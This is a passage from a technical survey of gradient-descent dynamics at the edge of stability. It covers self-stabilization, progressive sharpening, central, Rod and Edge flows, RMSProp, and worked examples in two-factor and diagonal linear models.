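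A continuous approximation makes this precise. Let X stand for |x| and Y for y, with each training step counting as a time η. Then

dX/dt = XY, dY/dt = α − βX²/2

A change of variables turns these equations into the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, in which two populations rise and fall in turn. As Damian and colleagues show, the following quantity stays constant along every solution:

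r − log r − 1 + Y²/α, where r = βX²/(2α)

Each solution is therefore a closed loop around the balance point, where the quantity is zero. When X starts at 0.5, the quantity is about 1.20, so X varies between 0.5 and 2.62 and Y between −1.10 and 1.10. When X starts at 2, X varies between 0.90 and 2 and Y between −0.55 and 0.55.

The step-by-step version swings wider than this, with a peak of 2.97. Near the balance point, its loops spiral outwards, growing by about 1% per step with these values. Real networks have some damping that the simple version leaves out. For example, if the loss has curvature λ along ∇S, each step also multiplies the existing y by 1 − ηλ. The loops then spiral inwards when λ exceeds 2ηα, which is 0.2 here, or one hundredth of the sharpness.

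### Descent under a constraint

The two variables describe motion in only two directions, and gradient descent continues to lower the loss in all the others. To describe the whole path, Damian and colleagues compare it with projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies a set of constraints. Here the constraints are that S ≤ 2/η and that the gradient has no component along u. The second keeps the path on the valley floor. To a close approximation, each step of this constrained path is a gradient step with its components along u and ∇S removed.

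Their main theorem establishes that gradient descent stays close to the constrained path, and that a fuller version of the two-variable system predicts the gap. Let w be the real parameters and w† the corresponding point on the constrained path. Then, up to small errors,

L(w) ≈ L(w†) + x²/η

S(w) ≈ 2/η + y + (∇S · u)x

The term x²/η is the height ½Sx² of the valley wall when S = 2/η. It makes the loss fall unevenly at the edge of stability, because it rises and falls with the oscillation while the loss on the constrained path falls at every step. The last term in the sharpness formula changes sign at every step, so it largely cancels in a two-step average.

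The theorem's errors depend on ε = η√α, and it applies only for a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. A small loop around the balance point takes about 4.4/ε steps, or 44 in the numerical example, so the guarantee covers a fixed number of cycles however small ε is. Damian and colleagues say they have not proved that gradient descent eventually converges to a solution of the constrained problem.

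The theorem also depends on several assumptions about the constrained path:

- Descent keeps raising the sharpness. α stays positive, and the angle between −∇L and ∇S stays well below a right angle.
- Only one eigenvalue is at the threshold. The second largest stays below c/η for some fixed c less than 2.
- The fourth derivatives of the loss are not too large compared with the third, so that the cubic approximation holds over the range of the swings.
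- The third derivatives are small in combinations of directions that leave out u, the Hessian is small along the predicted displacement away from u, and any negative eigenvalues are small.
- The swings never become too small compared with the balance point.

### Tests on real networks

Damian and colleagues tested the predictions on a three-layer fully connected network and a three-layer convolutional network, both trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a two-layer transformer that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. All three used squared error. Once a run became unstable, they switched to 64-bit arithmetic because the system is very sensitive to rounding errors when |x| is small. From there they computed four paths side by side: gradient descent, gradient flow, the constrained path and the predicted motion around it.

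The predictions closely matched the measured loss, sharpness and distance from the constrained path. Gradient descent stayed close to the constrained path but diverged from gradient flow at a steady rate. After a few cycles, the oscillations settled at the balance point. Damian and colleagues also tested most of their assumptions by measurement and found that they generally held in these networks.

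The predictions used values of α, ∇S and the Hessian measured along the constrained path of the same network. The experiments therefore test whether the feedback works as described, not whether the theory can predict from the initial parameters where training will go. Damian and colleagues also stopped each run when the second eigenvalue reached 1.9/η. More eigenvalues usually reach the threshold later in training, so these tests cover only the early part of training at the edge of stability. With several unstable eigenvalues, the motion looked much more chaotic.

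The assumption about fourth derivatives failed in some experiments, especially with logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) and with a ResNet-18. For these cases, Damian and colleagues replaced the quadratic shape of the valley wall with the shape they measured along u. The modified predictions matched gradient descent in every setting they tried.

This version suggests why the sharpness settles further above 2/η with cross-entropy than with squared error, which Cohen and colleagues could not explain. Suppose the loss along u differs from a parabola by kx⁴/24. The steady oscillation still has amplitude δ = √(2α/β), because that amplitude balances the sharpening. But the size of each step depends on the slope of the loss at x = δ, while the sharpness is the second derivative there. On a parabola, the slope is the second derivative times δ. With the quartic term, this relation no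 longer holds, and the sharpness settles at 2/η + kδ²/3, which is above the threshold if k is positive and below it if k is negative. In the experiments, k was usually negative when a run first became unstable and gradually became positive.

### A ceiling on sharpness, not a search for the flattest minimum

The constrained problem is to minimize the loss subject to S ≤ 2/η. It does not favor flatter minima among those that satisfy the constraint and have the same loss.

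The two-variable system leads to the same conclusion. The force that lowers sharpness is proportional to x², and the swings die out below the threshold. If α were zero, the sharpness in a run starting at x = 0.5 and y = 0 with β = 1 would settle about 0.35 below the threshold, even if a flatter minimum lay further along the manifold. When α is positive, the sharpness rises back to the threshold.

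Damian and colleagues' theorem supports the claim that gradient descent keeps the sharpness below a limit, but not their stronger claim that it "implicitly minimizes the sharpness." Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), by contrast, is a training method that minimizes the highest loss within a small distance of the current parameters, which they describe as roughly equivalent to looking for the flattest global minimum.

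The same limit does lead to a search for flatness in some networks with normalization layers, when they are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Multiplying all the weights of such a network by a constant leaves its output unchanged but divides the sharpness by the square of that constant. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, which raises the sharpness until it reaches 2/η. From there, the weights can shrink further only if their direction changes to one with lower sharpness, so the penalty on length becomes a penalty on the sharpness of the direction. Damian and colleagues derive this informally and credit Lyu and colleagues with the underlying proof.

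Damian and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradients. With larger step sizes, the network trained faster and generalized better. They attribute the better generalization to the lower limit on sharpness, but the step size also changes other aspects of the path, so the experiment does not show that lower sharpness caused the improvement.

### Why the sharpness rises in the first place

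Self-stabilization explains what happens at the threshold, but Damian and colleagues assume that α is positive and don't explain why sharpness rises as neural networks train. Without this progressive sharpening, many runs would never reach the threshold, and the step size would have little effect on which minimum they converged to.

Li, Wang and Li (2022), in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, trace the rise to the network's last layer. They study classifiers with one output, targets of 1 and −1, and squared error. The output is a weighted sum of features computed by the earlier layers, so larger output weights make it more sensitive to changes in those layers, and this sensitivity accounts for most of the sharpness. Under gradient flow, the squared length of the output weights A changes at the rate

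d‖A‖²/dt = −(4/n) Σᵢ fᵢ(fᵢ − yᵢ)

where fᵢ is the output for example i and yᵢ here is its target. Take a single example with a target of 1. At an output of 0.4, the product f(f − 1) is −0.24, so the weights grow. At an output of 1.5, the product is 0.75, so they shrink. A network that starts with outputs near zero has to increase them to fit the targets, and its output weights grow as it does so. At the edge of stability, the swings eventually make the errors larger than the targets themselves, which shrinks the output weights and lowers the sharpness.

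In experiments with a linear network, a five-layer tanh network and a ResNet-18, the length of the output weights and the sharpness rose and fell together most of the time. But over longer periods in the ResNet-18, the output weights kept growing while the sharpness hovered around 2/η. Li and colleagues conclude that the other layers must also affect the sharpness.

Their proof covers two-layer networks without activation functions, under conditions on the width and the data. It shows that the sharpness rises at every step until the error is small or the largest eigenvalue of a closely related matrix passes 1/η, which is half the stability threshold. They add further assumptions, including an upper bound on the sharpness, to describe the behaviour at the edge.

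Sharpening can occur without the layered structure of a neural network. Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022), in *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability*, study models whose outputs are quadratic functions of the parameters. Suppose a model's error is z = ½(p² − 0.01q²) and its loss is ½z². At p = 1 and q = 20, the error is −1.5. Gradient flow removes this error mainly by increasing p to about 1.99, while q hardly changes. But a larger p makes the output more sensitive to changes in p, so the squared length of the output's gradient, which equals the sharpness at a perfect fit, rises from 1.04 to about 4.

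Agarwala and colleagues prove that, for a model of this form with one large positive coefficient and one small negative one, gradient descent can end with sharpness just below 2/η for a range of step sizes and starting points. This does not happen if the two coefficients are equal in size. They also show that in large models with random coefficients, the curvature at the start of training has an expected rate of change of zero but a positive expected acceleration, which grows with the spread of the initial errors. Rising curvature is therefore common in such models, although the theorem covers only the first moments of training.

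*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) describes a different mechanism and proves that the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. The model uses logistic loss, whose curvature is greatest at the decision boundary. When training starts within the narrow range of parameters that the proof covers, it moves some examples closer to this boundary, which raises the sharpness. The proof also requires a step size of at least 0.9.

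A general explanation of sharpening would also have to account for the effects of depth, dataset size and batch size, which *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) summarizes. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, argue that sharpening is not universal. They trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 in batches of 4,096 images, with ten optimizers and step sizes from 10⁻⁷ upwards. At the smallest step sizes, the sharpness ended below its initial value. But every run had 200,000 steps, so plain SGD with a step size of 10⁻⁷ covered a total training time (steps multiplied by step size) of only 0.02. Those runs may have ended before sharpening began.

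With the step size adjusted for each optimizer's momentum, sharpness rose along nearly the same curve for the different optimizers until it was close to the edge of stability. The shape of the curve depended on the network. This suggests that progressive sharpening comes from the network, the data and the loss, while the optimizer sets the level at which it stops.

### An identity for the average curvature

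Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, objects that self-stabilization applies only near the threshold and does not explain why training gets there. His alternative starts from the change in the loss over one step. Let dₖ be the step from wₖ to wₖ₊₁, and let rₖ be a weighted average of the curvature along it. For gradient descent,

L(wₖ) − L(wₖ₊₁) = ½‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ)

When one adds up all the steps, the losses in between cancel and only the total fall in the loss remains. Let E be the sum of the squared step lengths. Then the average of rₖ, weighted by squared step length, is

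2/η − 2(L(w₀) − L(w_K))/E

after K steps. The total fall in the loss cannot exceed a fixed amount if the loss has a lower bound. If E keeps growing, the average curvature must therefore approach 2/η. Litman also shows that somewhere along each step the sharpness is at least rₖ, so the run must pass through points whose sharpness is close to 2/η or higher. In his experiments with four step sizes, the weighted average converged to 2/η over 4,000 steps.

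The identity is exact, but it does not imply that every run reaches the threshold. For the quadratic loss ½Sx² with S = 5, η = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, each step halves x, so the squared step lengths sum to only E = 1/3 while the loss falls by 2.5. The formula correctly gives an average curvature of 20 − 15 = 5, well below the threshold of 20. When a run converges smoothly, E stays finite and nothing pushes the curvature upwards.

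E keeps growing when the parameters keep bouncing across a valley, as they do at the edge of stability. The identity then gives the average curvature without any assumption about α or the number of unstable eigenvalues, but it does not explain why the bouncing starts or why it continues without diverging. Litman acknowledges that his theorems do not predict how long training stays near 2/η or how the loss falls there. In a run that begins below the threshold, the sharpness must rise to 2/η before the bouncing can start, and none of these works proves that this rise happens in a deep nonlinear network.

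## Equations for the averaged path

Damian and colleagues' theorem covers gradient descent only while a single eigenvalue is at the threshold. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) handles several eigenvalues at the threshold by averaging out the oscillations instead of following them step by step. Its "central flow" is a differential equation for the smoothed path, which is enough to determine which region of parameter space a run moves into.

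### Why a small-step correction fails

If one unit of time stands for one training step, gradient flow is dw/dt = −η∇L(w). In 2021, Barrett and Dherin proposed a correction for the finite step size. The gradient changes along each step, and to first order this has the same effect as adding a penalty on the squared length of the gradient:

dw/dt = −η∇[L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²]

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, use a quadratic loss to show why such corrections break down. On ½Sx², gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS at every step. A smooth curve through these points would have to change at the rate

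log(1 − ηS) = −ηS − (ηS)²/2 − (ηS)³/3 − …

The first term is gradient flow and the second is the gradient-norm penalty. When ηS = 0.5, gradient descent halves x at each step. Gradient flow multiplies it by 0.61 and the corrected flow by 0.54, so the correction reduces the error. At the threshold, ηS = 2 and gradient descent multiplies x by −1, which leaves its size unchanged. Gradient flow multiplies x by 0.14 per step and the corrected flow by 0.02, so the correction increases the error.

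Adding more terms does not help, because the series diverges once ηS exceeds 1. Beyond that point x changes sign at every step, and no first-order differential equation for x alone can reproduce this. When Cohen and colleagues tried the corrected flow on neural networks, it was slightly more accurate than gradient flow below the threshold but failed at the edge of stability.

### Averaging out the oscillation

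Suppose that gradient descent oscillates along the sharpest direction u around a slowly moving center w. At displacement x, the third-order expansion gives a gradient of ∇L + Sxu + ½x²∇S. Now average over many swings, on the assumption that they are fast compared with everything else. The displacement x averages to zero, so the middle term disappears. Its square does not, and if σ² is the average of x², the center follows

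dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

To find σ², Cohen and colleagues do not follow the growth and decay of individual swings. They take it as an observed fact that the sharpness stays near 2/η and ask which σ² would hold it exactly there. Along the path above, the sharpness changes at the rate

dS/dt = −η∇L · ∇S − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

These are the two opposing effects from the two-variable system, and they cancel when

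σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖²

This is 2α/β, the square of the amplitude at the balance point. Substituting it into the equation for the center gives

dw/dt = −η[∇L − (∇L · ∇S/‖∇S‖²)∇S]

The subtracted term is the component of ∇L along ∇S, so the center follows gradient flow with that component removed and moves along the surface where S = 2/η.

The three-parameter valley from the previous section is a numerical example of this. On its floor, −∇L is (0, 1, 1) and ∇S is (0, 1, 0), so gradient flow would increase y and z at the same rate. The formula gives σ² = 2, so the central flow keeps y fixed and moves only along z, and the loss falls by η per step instead of 2η under gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss along the central flow never rises and never falls faster than under gradient flow from the same point.

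This path is nearly the same as the constrained path of Damian and colleagues, but they added the requirement that the gradient have no component along u. Dropping that requirement extends the theory to some models that theirs could not cover.

The sharpness penalty ½σ²∇S only prevents the sharpness from rising above 2/η, as in the constrained problem. If ordinary descent would lower the sharpness by itself, σ² is zero and the central flow follows the gradient-flow path away from the edge. In this model, a larger step size moves the parameters faster, but it changes their route only by lowering the boundary S = 2/η, which confines them to a smaller region.

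### Several unstable directions

With several eigenvalues at the threshold, the displacement is a vector δ that lies in the span of their eigenvectors. A covariance matrix Σ, the average of δδᵀ, takes the place of σ². For two unstable directions it contains three separate numbers: the variance along each direction and the extent to which the two oscillations move together. The equation becomes

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩]

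where ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the gradient acts on H while Σ is held fixed. If there is only one unstable direction, Σ is σ²uuᵀ and the earlier equation returns.

Three conditions determine Σ:

- No eigenvalue at 2/η may rise any further.
- The oscillation lies only along eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is 2/η.
- The variance along every direction is zero or positive.

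Cohen and colleagues show that exactly one matrix satisfies all three conditions. Finding it means solving a "semidefinite complementarity problem," which Regis and Chewi explain by comparing it to a ball on a floor. The floor can only push the ball up, and only while the two are in contact. Similarly, oscillation can only hold an eigenvalue down, and only while that eigenvalue is at the threshold, so an eigenvalue that would fall anyway can drop below the threshold.

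### Comparisons with gradient descent

To test the equations, Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent, the central flow and gradient flow from the same initial parameters. They used three image classifiers (a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer) on part of CIFAR-10, and three sequence models on a synthetic sorting task: a transformer, an LSTM (an older recurrent design) and Mamba (a more recent alternative to the transformer). They trained each network with both squared error and cross-entropy.

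The parameters of gradient descent generally stayed close to those of the central flow, while their distance from those of gradient flow grew much larger. Gradient descent and the central flow also generally agreed in their predictions on test examples, while gradient flow produced a different sequence of predictions.

In a vision transformer trained with squared error and η = 0.01, the largest Hessian eigenvalue reached the threshold of 2/η = 200 at around step 2,900, and the second largest reached it at around step 3,600. The rank of Σ rose from zero to one at the first crossing and to two at the second. Just after the first crossing, gradient flow was briefly closer to gradient descent than the central flow was, because the central flow starts to hold the sharpness down as soon as it reaches 2/η, while the oscillations in gradient descent have to grow before they can do so.

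Cohen and colleagues also compared σ² and Σ with the size of the actual oscillations. They measured the squared displacement of gradient descent from the central flow along each eigenvector of Σ and smoothed it over time. The predicted variances matched these averages, even while three directions were unstable and the individual oscillations looked erratic. These results extend the evidence to the later part of training, which the tests by Damian and colleagues did not reach.

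The average loss exceeds the loss at the center by the sum of these variances divided by η, which extends the earlier x²/η term to several directions. In the three-parameter valley with η = 0.1, this excess is 2/0.1 = 20. With this excess added to the loss at the center, the central flow also predicted the smoothed training loss.

Gradient descent lowers the sharpness in bursts, whenever its oscillations become large. The central flow lowers it continuously, with the same average strength. Since the two paths stay close over thousands of steps, the long-run path must depend on the variance of the oscillations and hardly at all on the timing of each burst. The individual oscillations are highly sensitive to the starting conditions, but the gradients of the loss and the sharpness determine their variance, without any sampling noise.

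### Where the approximation breaks down

The derivation is informal, and the case for the central flow rests on these experiments. Cohen and colleagues found several conditions under which it becomes less accurate:

- **Large step sizes.** The error accumulates faster as η grows. With a very large η, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which never happens under the central flow.
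- **Cross-entropy.** The cubic approximation more often predicts the wrong Σ than with squared error, and large spikes more often throw gradient descent off the predicted path. Cohen and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for the difference.
- **Non-smooth networks.** ReLU units and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, often spoil the approximation. When Cohen and colleagues gradually changed a network's activation from a smooth function to ReLU, the accuracy declined along the way.

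The method also takes a lot of compute, because it must repeatedly calculate the top eigenvectors and the corresponding third derivatives. All the tests therefore used small networks and small datasets. Cohen and colleagues expect similar results at larger scales, because the edge of stability looks much the same there, but they could not test this.

"Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows" does not derive a central flow for momentum or SGD. According to the paper, it is unclear whether the parameters oscillate around any deterministic path when batches are random. An equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs without predicting the parameters. The paper also leaves generalization aside, on the grounds that the best results usually require small batches as well as large steps. The central flow therefore describes where the step size alone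 takes the parameters, but not how much gradient noise would change their path.

### RMSProp and the drift towards lower curvature

RMSProp is Adam without momentum. It divides each parameter's step by √ν, where ν is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. Cohen and colleagues first analyze a simpler version that uses a single ν for the whole network, a running average of ‖∇L‖². This version's effective step size is η/√ν, so the stability threshold is ηS/√ν = 2.

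Oscillation can restore stability in two ways here. It lowers S, as before, and it also makes the gradients larger, which raises ν and shortens the steps. At the edge, the effective step size averages 2/S, the largest value that is stable at the current sharpness. The center follows

dw/dt = −(2/S)[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

The setting η no longer appears in the speed and affects only σ², which increases with η. In the simplest case, ν has no memory and every step has length η. The parameters then bounce between points about η/2 on either side of the center, so σ² is roughly η²/4.

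This changes how the optimizer selects a minimum. Under gradient descent, σ² falls to zero when nothing is pushing the sharpness up. For the simplified RMSProp, the formula keeps σ² positive even where the gradient at the center is zero, as long as ν is still being updated. The center can then keep drifting along a manifold of minima towards lower sharpness. This is much closer to a search for flat minima than what gradient descent does, which is to impose a ceiling on sharpness.

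The drift also eventually speeds up training. Cohen and colleagues compared the central flow with a version that had the same step size, 2/S, but no sharpness penalty. The penalty slowed progress at first, but the flow with the penalty later reached flatter regions, where 2/S is larger, and overtook the other. They call this "acceleration via regularization" and found the same pattern for full RMSProp.

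Full RMSProp has a separate step size for each parameter, so it favors a different kind of flatness. When η is large and ν has a short memory, it penalizes the sum of the inverse step sizes, with the step sizes chosen to make this sum as small as stability allows. Suppose two minima have diagonal Hessians, one with curvatures 10 and 0 and the other with 6 and 6. The first is sharper, but it is flatter by this measure because its inverse step sizes add up to 5, compared with 6 for the second. The RMSProp equations were somewhat less accurate than those for gradient descent, as measured by distance in parameter space.

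### Rod Flow: following both ends of the swing

The central flow uses derivatives at the center to estimate what happens on the valley walls. Regis and Chewi's Rod Flow instead uses the gradients at the two ends of each swing. Let w be the midpoint of two consecutive iterates and δ half the difference between them. Since δ changes sign at every step, they track the matrix Σ = δδᵀ, which changes slowly. Writing g₊ and g₋ for the gradients at w + δ and w − δ, they obtain

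dw/dt = −(η/2)(g₊ + g₋) + a correction of order η²

dΣ/dt = (η²/4)(g₊g₊ᵀ + g₋g₋ᵀ) − 2Σ

Without the correction, the step-by-step versions of these equations are exact. Regis and Chewi introduce the approximation when they make time continuous. For a quadratic loss with the center at the minimum, Σ grows at the rate η²S²/2 − 2, which is zero at S = 2/η. The threshold therefore follows from the equations, whereas Cohen and colleagues impose it.

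Using the endpoints helps when the curvature changes a lot within one swing. For example, the loss 10.5w² − ¼w⁴ has curvature 21 at zero, just above the threshold of 20 for η = 0.1. Gradient descent started at 0.7 ends up jumping between 1 and −1, and Rod Flow has a stable solution with exactly this center, 0, and amplitude, 1. The central flow, also started at 0.7, moves toward zero but stops at about 0.58, where the curvature reaches 20. Regis and Chewi report a similar error on a two-parameter loss, where the central flow ended up between the iterates and their average.

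Regis and Chewi trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer on 1,000 examples each. Rod Flow and the central flow both stayed orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on the convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on the other two. It was also much faster, taking about 17 milliseconds per iteration however many eigenvalues were at the threshold. The central flow took 142 milliseconds with one such eigenvalue and 296 with four.

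However, Regis and Chewi started the flows only after gradient descent had run for 20,000 to 27,000 steps and its oscillations had settled. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, ran Rod Flow through the onset of the edge of stability in a small fully connected network. The sharpness rose well past 2/η, as it does under gradient flow. Before the oscillation has grown, the downhill gradient dominates both g₊ and g₋. The growth term for Σ then does not depend on Σ, so crossing 2/η does not trigger the exponential growth that would bring the sharpness back down.

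### Edge Flow: recovering the onset

Marion's model tracks the center w, a unit vector u for the direction of the oscillation, and its amplitude x. If each gradient descent step counts as a time η, the equations are

dw/dt = −½[∇L(w + xu) + ∇L(w − xu)]

du/dt = 2[Hu − (uᵀHu)u]

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The first equation averages the gradients at the two ends, as Rod Flow does. The second turns u towards the sharpest direction. The third is the amplitude equation from the two-variable system of Damian and colleagues. Because x takes time to respond, the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then oscillates around it with decreasing amplitude, as it does under gradient descent. The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, so it omits the overshoot and oscillation.

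| | Central flow | Rod Flow | Edge Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked besides the center | Covariance matrix Σ over all unstable directions | Matrix Σ for half the difference between iterates | One direction u and one amplitude x |
| How the amplitude is set | Solved at each instant to hold S at 2/η | By its own differential equation | By its own differential equation |
| Behavior at the onset | Sharpness stops at 2/η | Sharpness keeps rising | Sharpness overshoots, then settles |
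| Main computation per update | Top eigenvectors, third derivatives and a matrix problem | Two gradients, two Hessian-vector products and a small matrix update | Two gradients and one Hessian-vector product |

One Edge Flow update takes about as much compute as three steps of gradient descent. Marion used eight updates for each step of gradient descent in the main experiments, so the simulation took roughly 24 times as much compute as the training run.

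Edge Flow tracked gradient descent on a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, each trained with both losses on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. Marion compared it with the central flow only on the convolutional network with squared error and on one small fully connected network. On the convolutional network, the two flows stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent. Edge Flow's advantage is therefore mainly in the first oscillations, although it got their timing wrong because their frequency depends strongly on numerical settings.

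One of these settings is a lower limit on x. Without it, x would shrink almost to zero during the long stable phase and take too long to recover. Marion varied this limit from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ in a small fully connected network. A higher limit made the oscillation respond sooner, with a smaller overshoot and a smaller spike in the loss. But the amplitude always settled at the same level, which fits the central flow, where the loss landscape determines the variance. Marion suggests that a little noise along the sharpest direction would likewise make real training more stable at the onset.

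Splitting each step into eight smaller updates suppressed the loss spikes in the same network, but the sharpness still settled near 2/η. The average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation can therefore keep the sharpness down without the usual spikes.

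## Small models in which the chosen minimum can be calculated

The flows in the previous section follow gradient descent closely, but we have to simulate them to find where they end. In a few small models, a short calculation gives the endpoint or a quantity that determines it. These models show which minima a step size rules out and which of the remaining minima a run reaches.

### Two factors and one training example

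Consider again the model that multiplies two parameters, now called x and y, and has to produce the output 1. Its loss is

L(x, y) = ½(1 − xy)²

As before, a minimum has xy = 1 and sharpness x² + y². The minima form a hyperbola, with one branch where both parameters are positive and another where both are negative.

Write r = 1 − xy for the residual, the amount by which the output misses the target. A step of gradient descent replaces x by x + ηry and y by y + ηrx. Adding and subtracting these two updates gives

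x + y → (1 + ηr)(x + y)

x − y → (1 − ηr)(x − y)

The product of x + y and x − y is Q = x² − y², which measures the imbalance between the factors. Each step therefore multiplies Q by exactly 1 − η²r². Under gradient flow, x changes at the rate ry and y at the rate rx, so Q changes at the rate 2xry − 2yrx = 0 and keeps its starting value.

Q also determines the sharpness at a minimum, which is √(Q² + 4) because (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + 4x²y² and xy = 1 there. Gradient flow from any starting point with x + y > 0 ends at a minimum on the positive branch, and the starting value of Q determines the sharpness of that minimum. Gradient descent reduces |Q| whenever η²r² is between 0 and 2, so it usually ends at a flatter minimum than gradient flow does.

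With small steps, the reduction in Q is negligible. From (3, 0.1) with η = 0.01, Q shrinks by about 0.03% over the whole run, and the final sharpness is about 9.21, as under gradient flow. This is far below the threshold of 200, so the run stays at the first minimum it reaches.

### Three runs at η = 0.4

With η = 0.4 the threshold is 5, and a minimum is stable only if |Q| is below √21, or about 4.58. Start at (2.3, 0.44), where xy = 1.012, so the model already fits the target almost perfectly. Gradient flow would move to a nearby minimum with sharpness 5.47. Gradient descent cannot settle there:

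| Step | xy | Q | √(Q² + 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.012 | 5.096 | 5.47 |
| 10 | 1.068 | 5.088 | 5.47 |
| 20 | 1.307 | 4.853 | 5.25 |
| 23 | 0.613 | 4.591 | 5.01 |
| 24 | 1.364 | 4.481 | 4.91 |
| 30 | 1.173 | 4.086 | 4.55 |
| Limit | 1.000 | 4.028 | 4.50 |

The output xy swings from one side of the target to the other, and the swings grow for 23 steps. By then the loss is about a thousand times its starting value. Q hardly changes at first, because η²r² is tiny while the residual is small. Once the swings are large, Q falls by 1–2% per step and passes the stability limit at step 24. The swings then die out over several steps, while Q keeps falling. The run ends near (2.06, 0.48) with a sharpness of 4.50, a tenth below the threshold.

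A start further from the minima behaves more violently. From (3, 0.1), the first three steps are:

| Step | x | y | ηr | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 0.100 | 0.280 | 8.990 |
| 1 | 3.028 | 0.940 | −0.739 | 8.285 |
| 2 | 2.334 | −1.296 | 1.610 | 3.766 |
| 3 | 0.247 | 2.461 | 0.157 | −5.997 |

At step 2, ηr is greater than 1, so the factor 1 − ηr is negative. This changes the sign of x − y, making y larger than x. The same step increases |Q|, because η²r² is 2.59. The run then oscillates for several steps and converges near (0.58, 1.71), with a sharpness of 3.27. Gradient flow would have converged to (3.02, 0.33), with a sharpness of 9.21.

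When the start moves slightly, to (3, 0.2), the difference x − y again changes sign on the third step. On the fourth step, ηr is −1.54, so 1 + ηr is negative and x + y changes sign too. The run crosses to the other branch and ends near (−1.37, −0.73), with a sharpness of 2.41.

All three runs use the same step size, and they end at 4.50, 3.27 and 2.41. The threshold predicts only that they end below 5. How far below depends on how large the residuals were during the run, and a small change in the starting point can change those greatly. Experiments with repeated runs are needed to find out whether real networks are equally sensitive.

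The flattest minima of this model are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both have Q = 0 and a sharpness of 2, so flatness does not determine which one gradient descent reaches. Swapping the factors of any other minimum, or reversing both signs, gives another minimum of equal sharpness.

### The same model with label noise

Full-batch gradient descent stops changing Q when r reaches zero. Label noise keeps the residual from staying at zero by replacing the target 1 with 1 + ε at each step, where ε is a new random number with mean zero and variance σ². The residual in the update is then r + ε, and by the same algebra, each step multiplies Q by exactly 1 − η²(r + ε)². Even when the model fits the clean target perfectly, Q shrinks by an average fraction of η²σ² per step.

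The noise also makes the output fluctuate, which adds to the effect. Close to a minimum with sharpness S, each step changes r to about (1 − ηS)r − ηSε. The variance of r settles at ησ²S/(2 − ηS), and adding σ² gives an average shrinkage of

2η²σ²/(2 − ηS)

per step. For example, take η = 0.1, noise that is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, and a minimum with Q = 4. The sharpness there is 4.47 and the threshold is 20, so full-batch gradient descent would stay put forever. With label noise, Q falls by about 0.3% per step. After roughly 800 steps it reaches 0.4, and the sharpness is 2.04.

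Label noise therefore keeps moving the parameters towards the flattest point of the branch long after they have become stable, which a step size alone does not do. Besides the factor η², the step size affects this movement through the denominator 2 − ηS, which shrinks as the sharpness approaches the threshold, so noise moves Q fastest where full-batch gradient descent is closest to unstable. With steps this small, though, 1 + η(r + ε) stays positive unless an extremely large fluctuation occurs, so the noise does not carry a run from one branch to the other. More general theories of label noise derive a similar drift for whole networks.

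### Diagonal linear networks: one imbalance per feature

In the xy model, every minimum gives the same prediction. Diagonal linear networks also multiply pairs of weights, but they have minima that give different predictions on new inputs. Such a network predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … from the input features x₁, x₂, …, where each coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ is the product of two trainable weights. With more features than training examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. A common test is sparse regression, in which only a few of the true coefficients are nonzero and the task is to find them.

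Let gᵢ be the slope of the training loss with respect to βᵢ, and let zᵢ = ηgᵢ. A step replaces uᵢ with uᵢ − zᵢvᵢ and vᵢ with vᵢ − zᵢuᵢ. This is the xy update with −zᵢ in place of ηr, so each step multiplies each feature's imbalance uᵢ² − vᵢ² by its own factor, 1 − zᵢ².

The imbalance matters because it determines how readily a coefficient grows. Researchers usually start with every uᵢ at √2·α and every vᵢ at zero, where α is a small number. Under gradient flow the imbalance stays at 2α², and βᵢ changes at the rate

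dβᵢ/dt = −2√(βᵢ² + α⁴) gᵢ

With α = 0.1, a coefficient at 1 moves 100 times as fast as one at zero with the same slope. Coefficients that grow early therefore account for most of the fit, while the others stay near zero. In the limit of small α, gradient flow converges to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients (the ℓ₁ norm). Under suitable conditions on the data, this is the sparse solution.

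Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, extended this description to finite steps and to mini-batches. They proved that if a run converges to a perfect fit, it reaches roughly the solution that gradient flow would have chosen from a different starting scale for each feature. The new scale αᵢ satisfies

αᵢ² = α² exp(−Gainᵢ), where Gainᵢ = −Σ log|1 − zᵢ²|

and the sum runs over all steps. The gain is the total logarithmic shrinkage of the imbalance of feature i. For small α, the network then approximately minimizes a weighted ℓ₁ norm, Σ log(1/αᵢ)|βᵢ|. A feature with a large gain has a large weight in this sum, so solutions that use it become less attractive.

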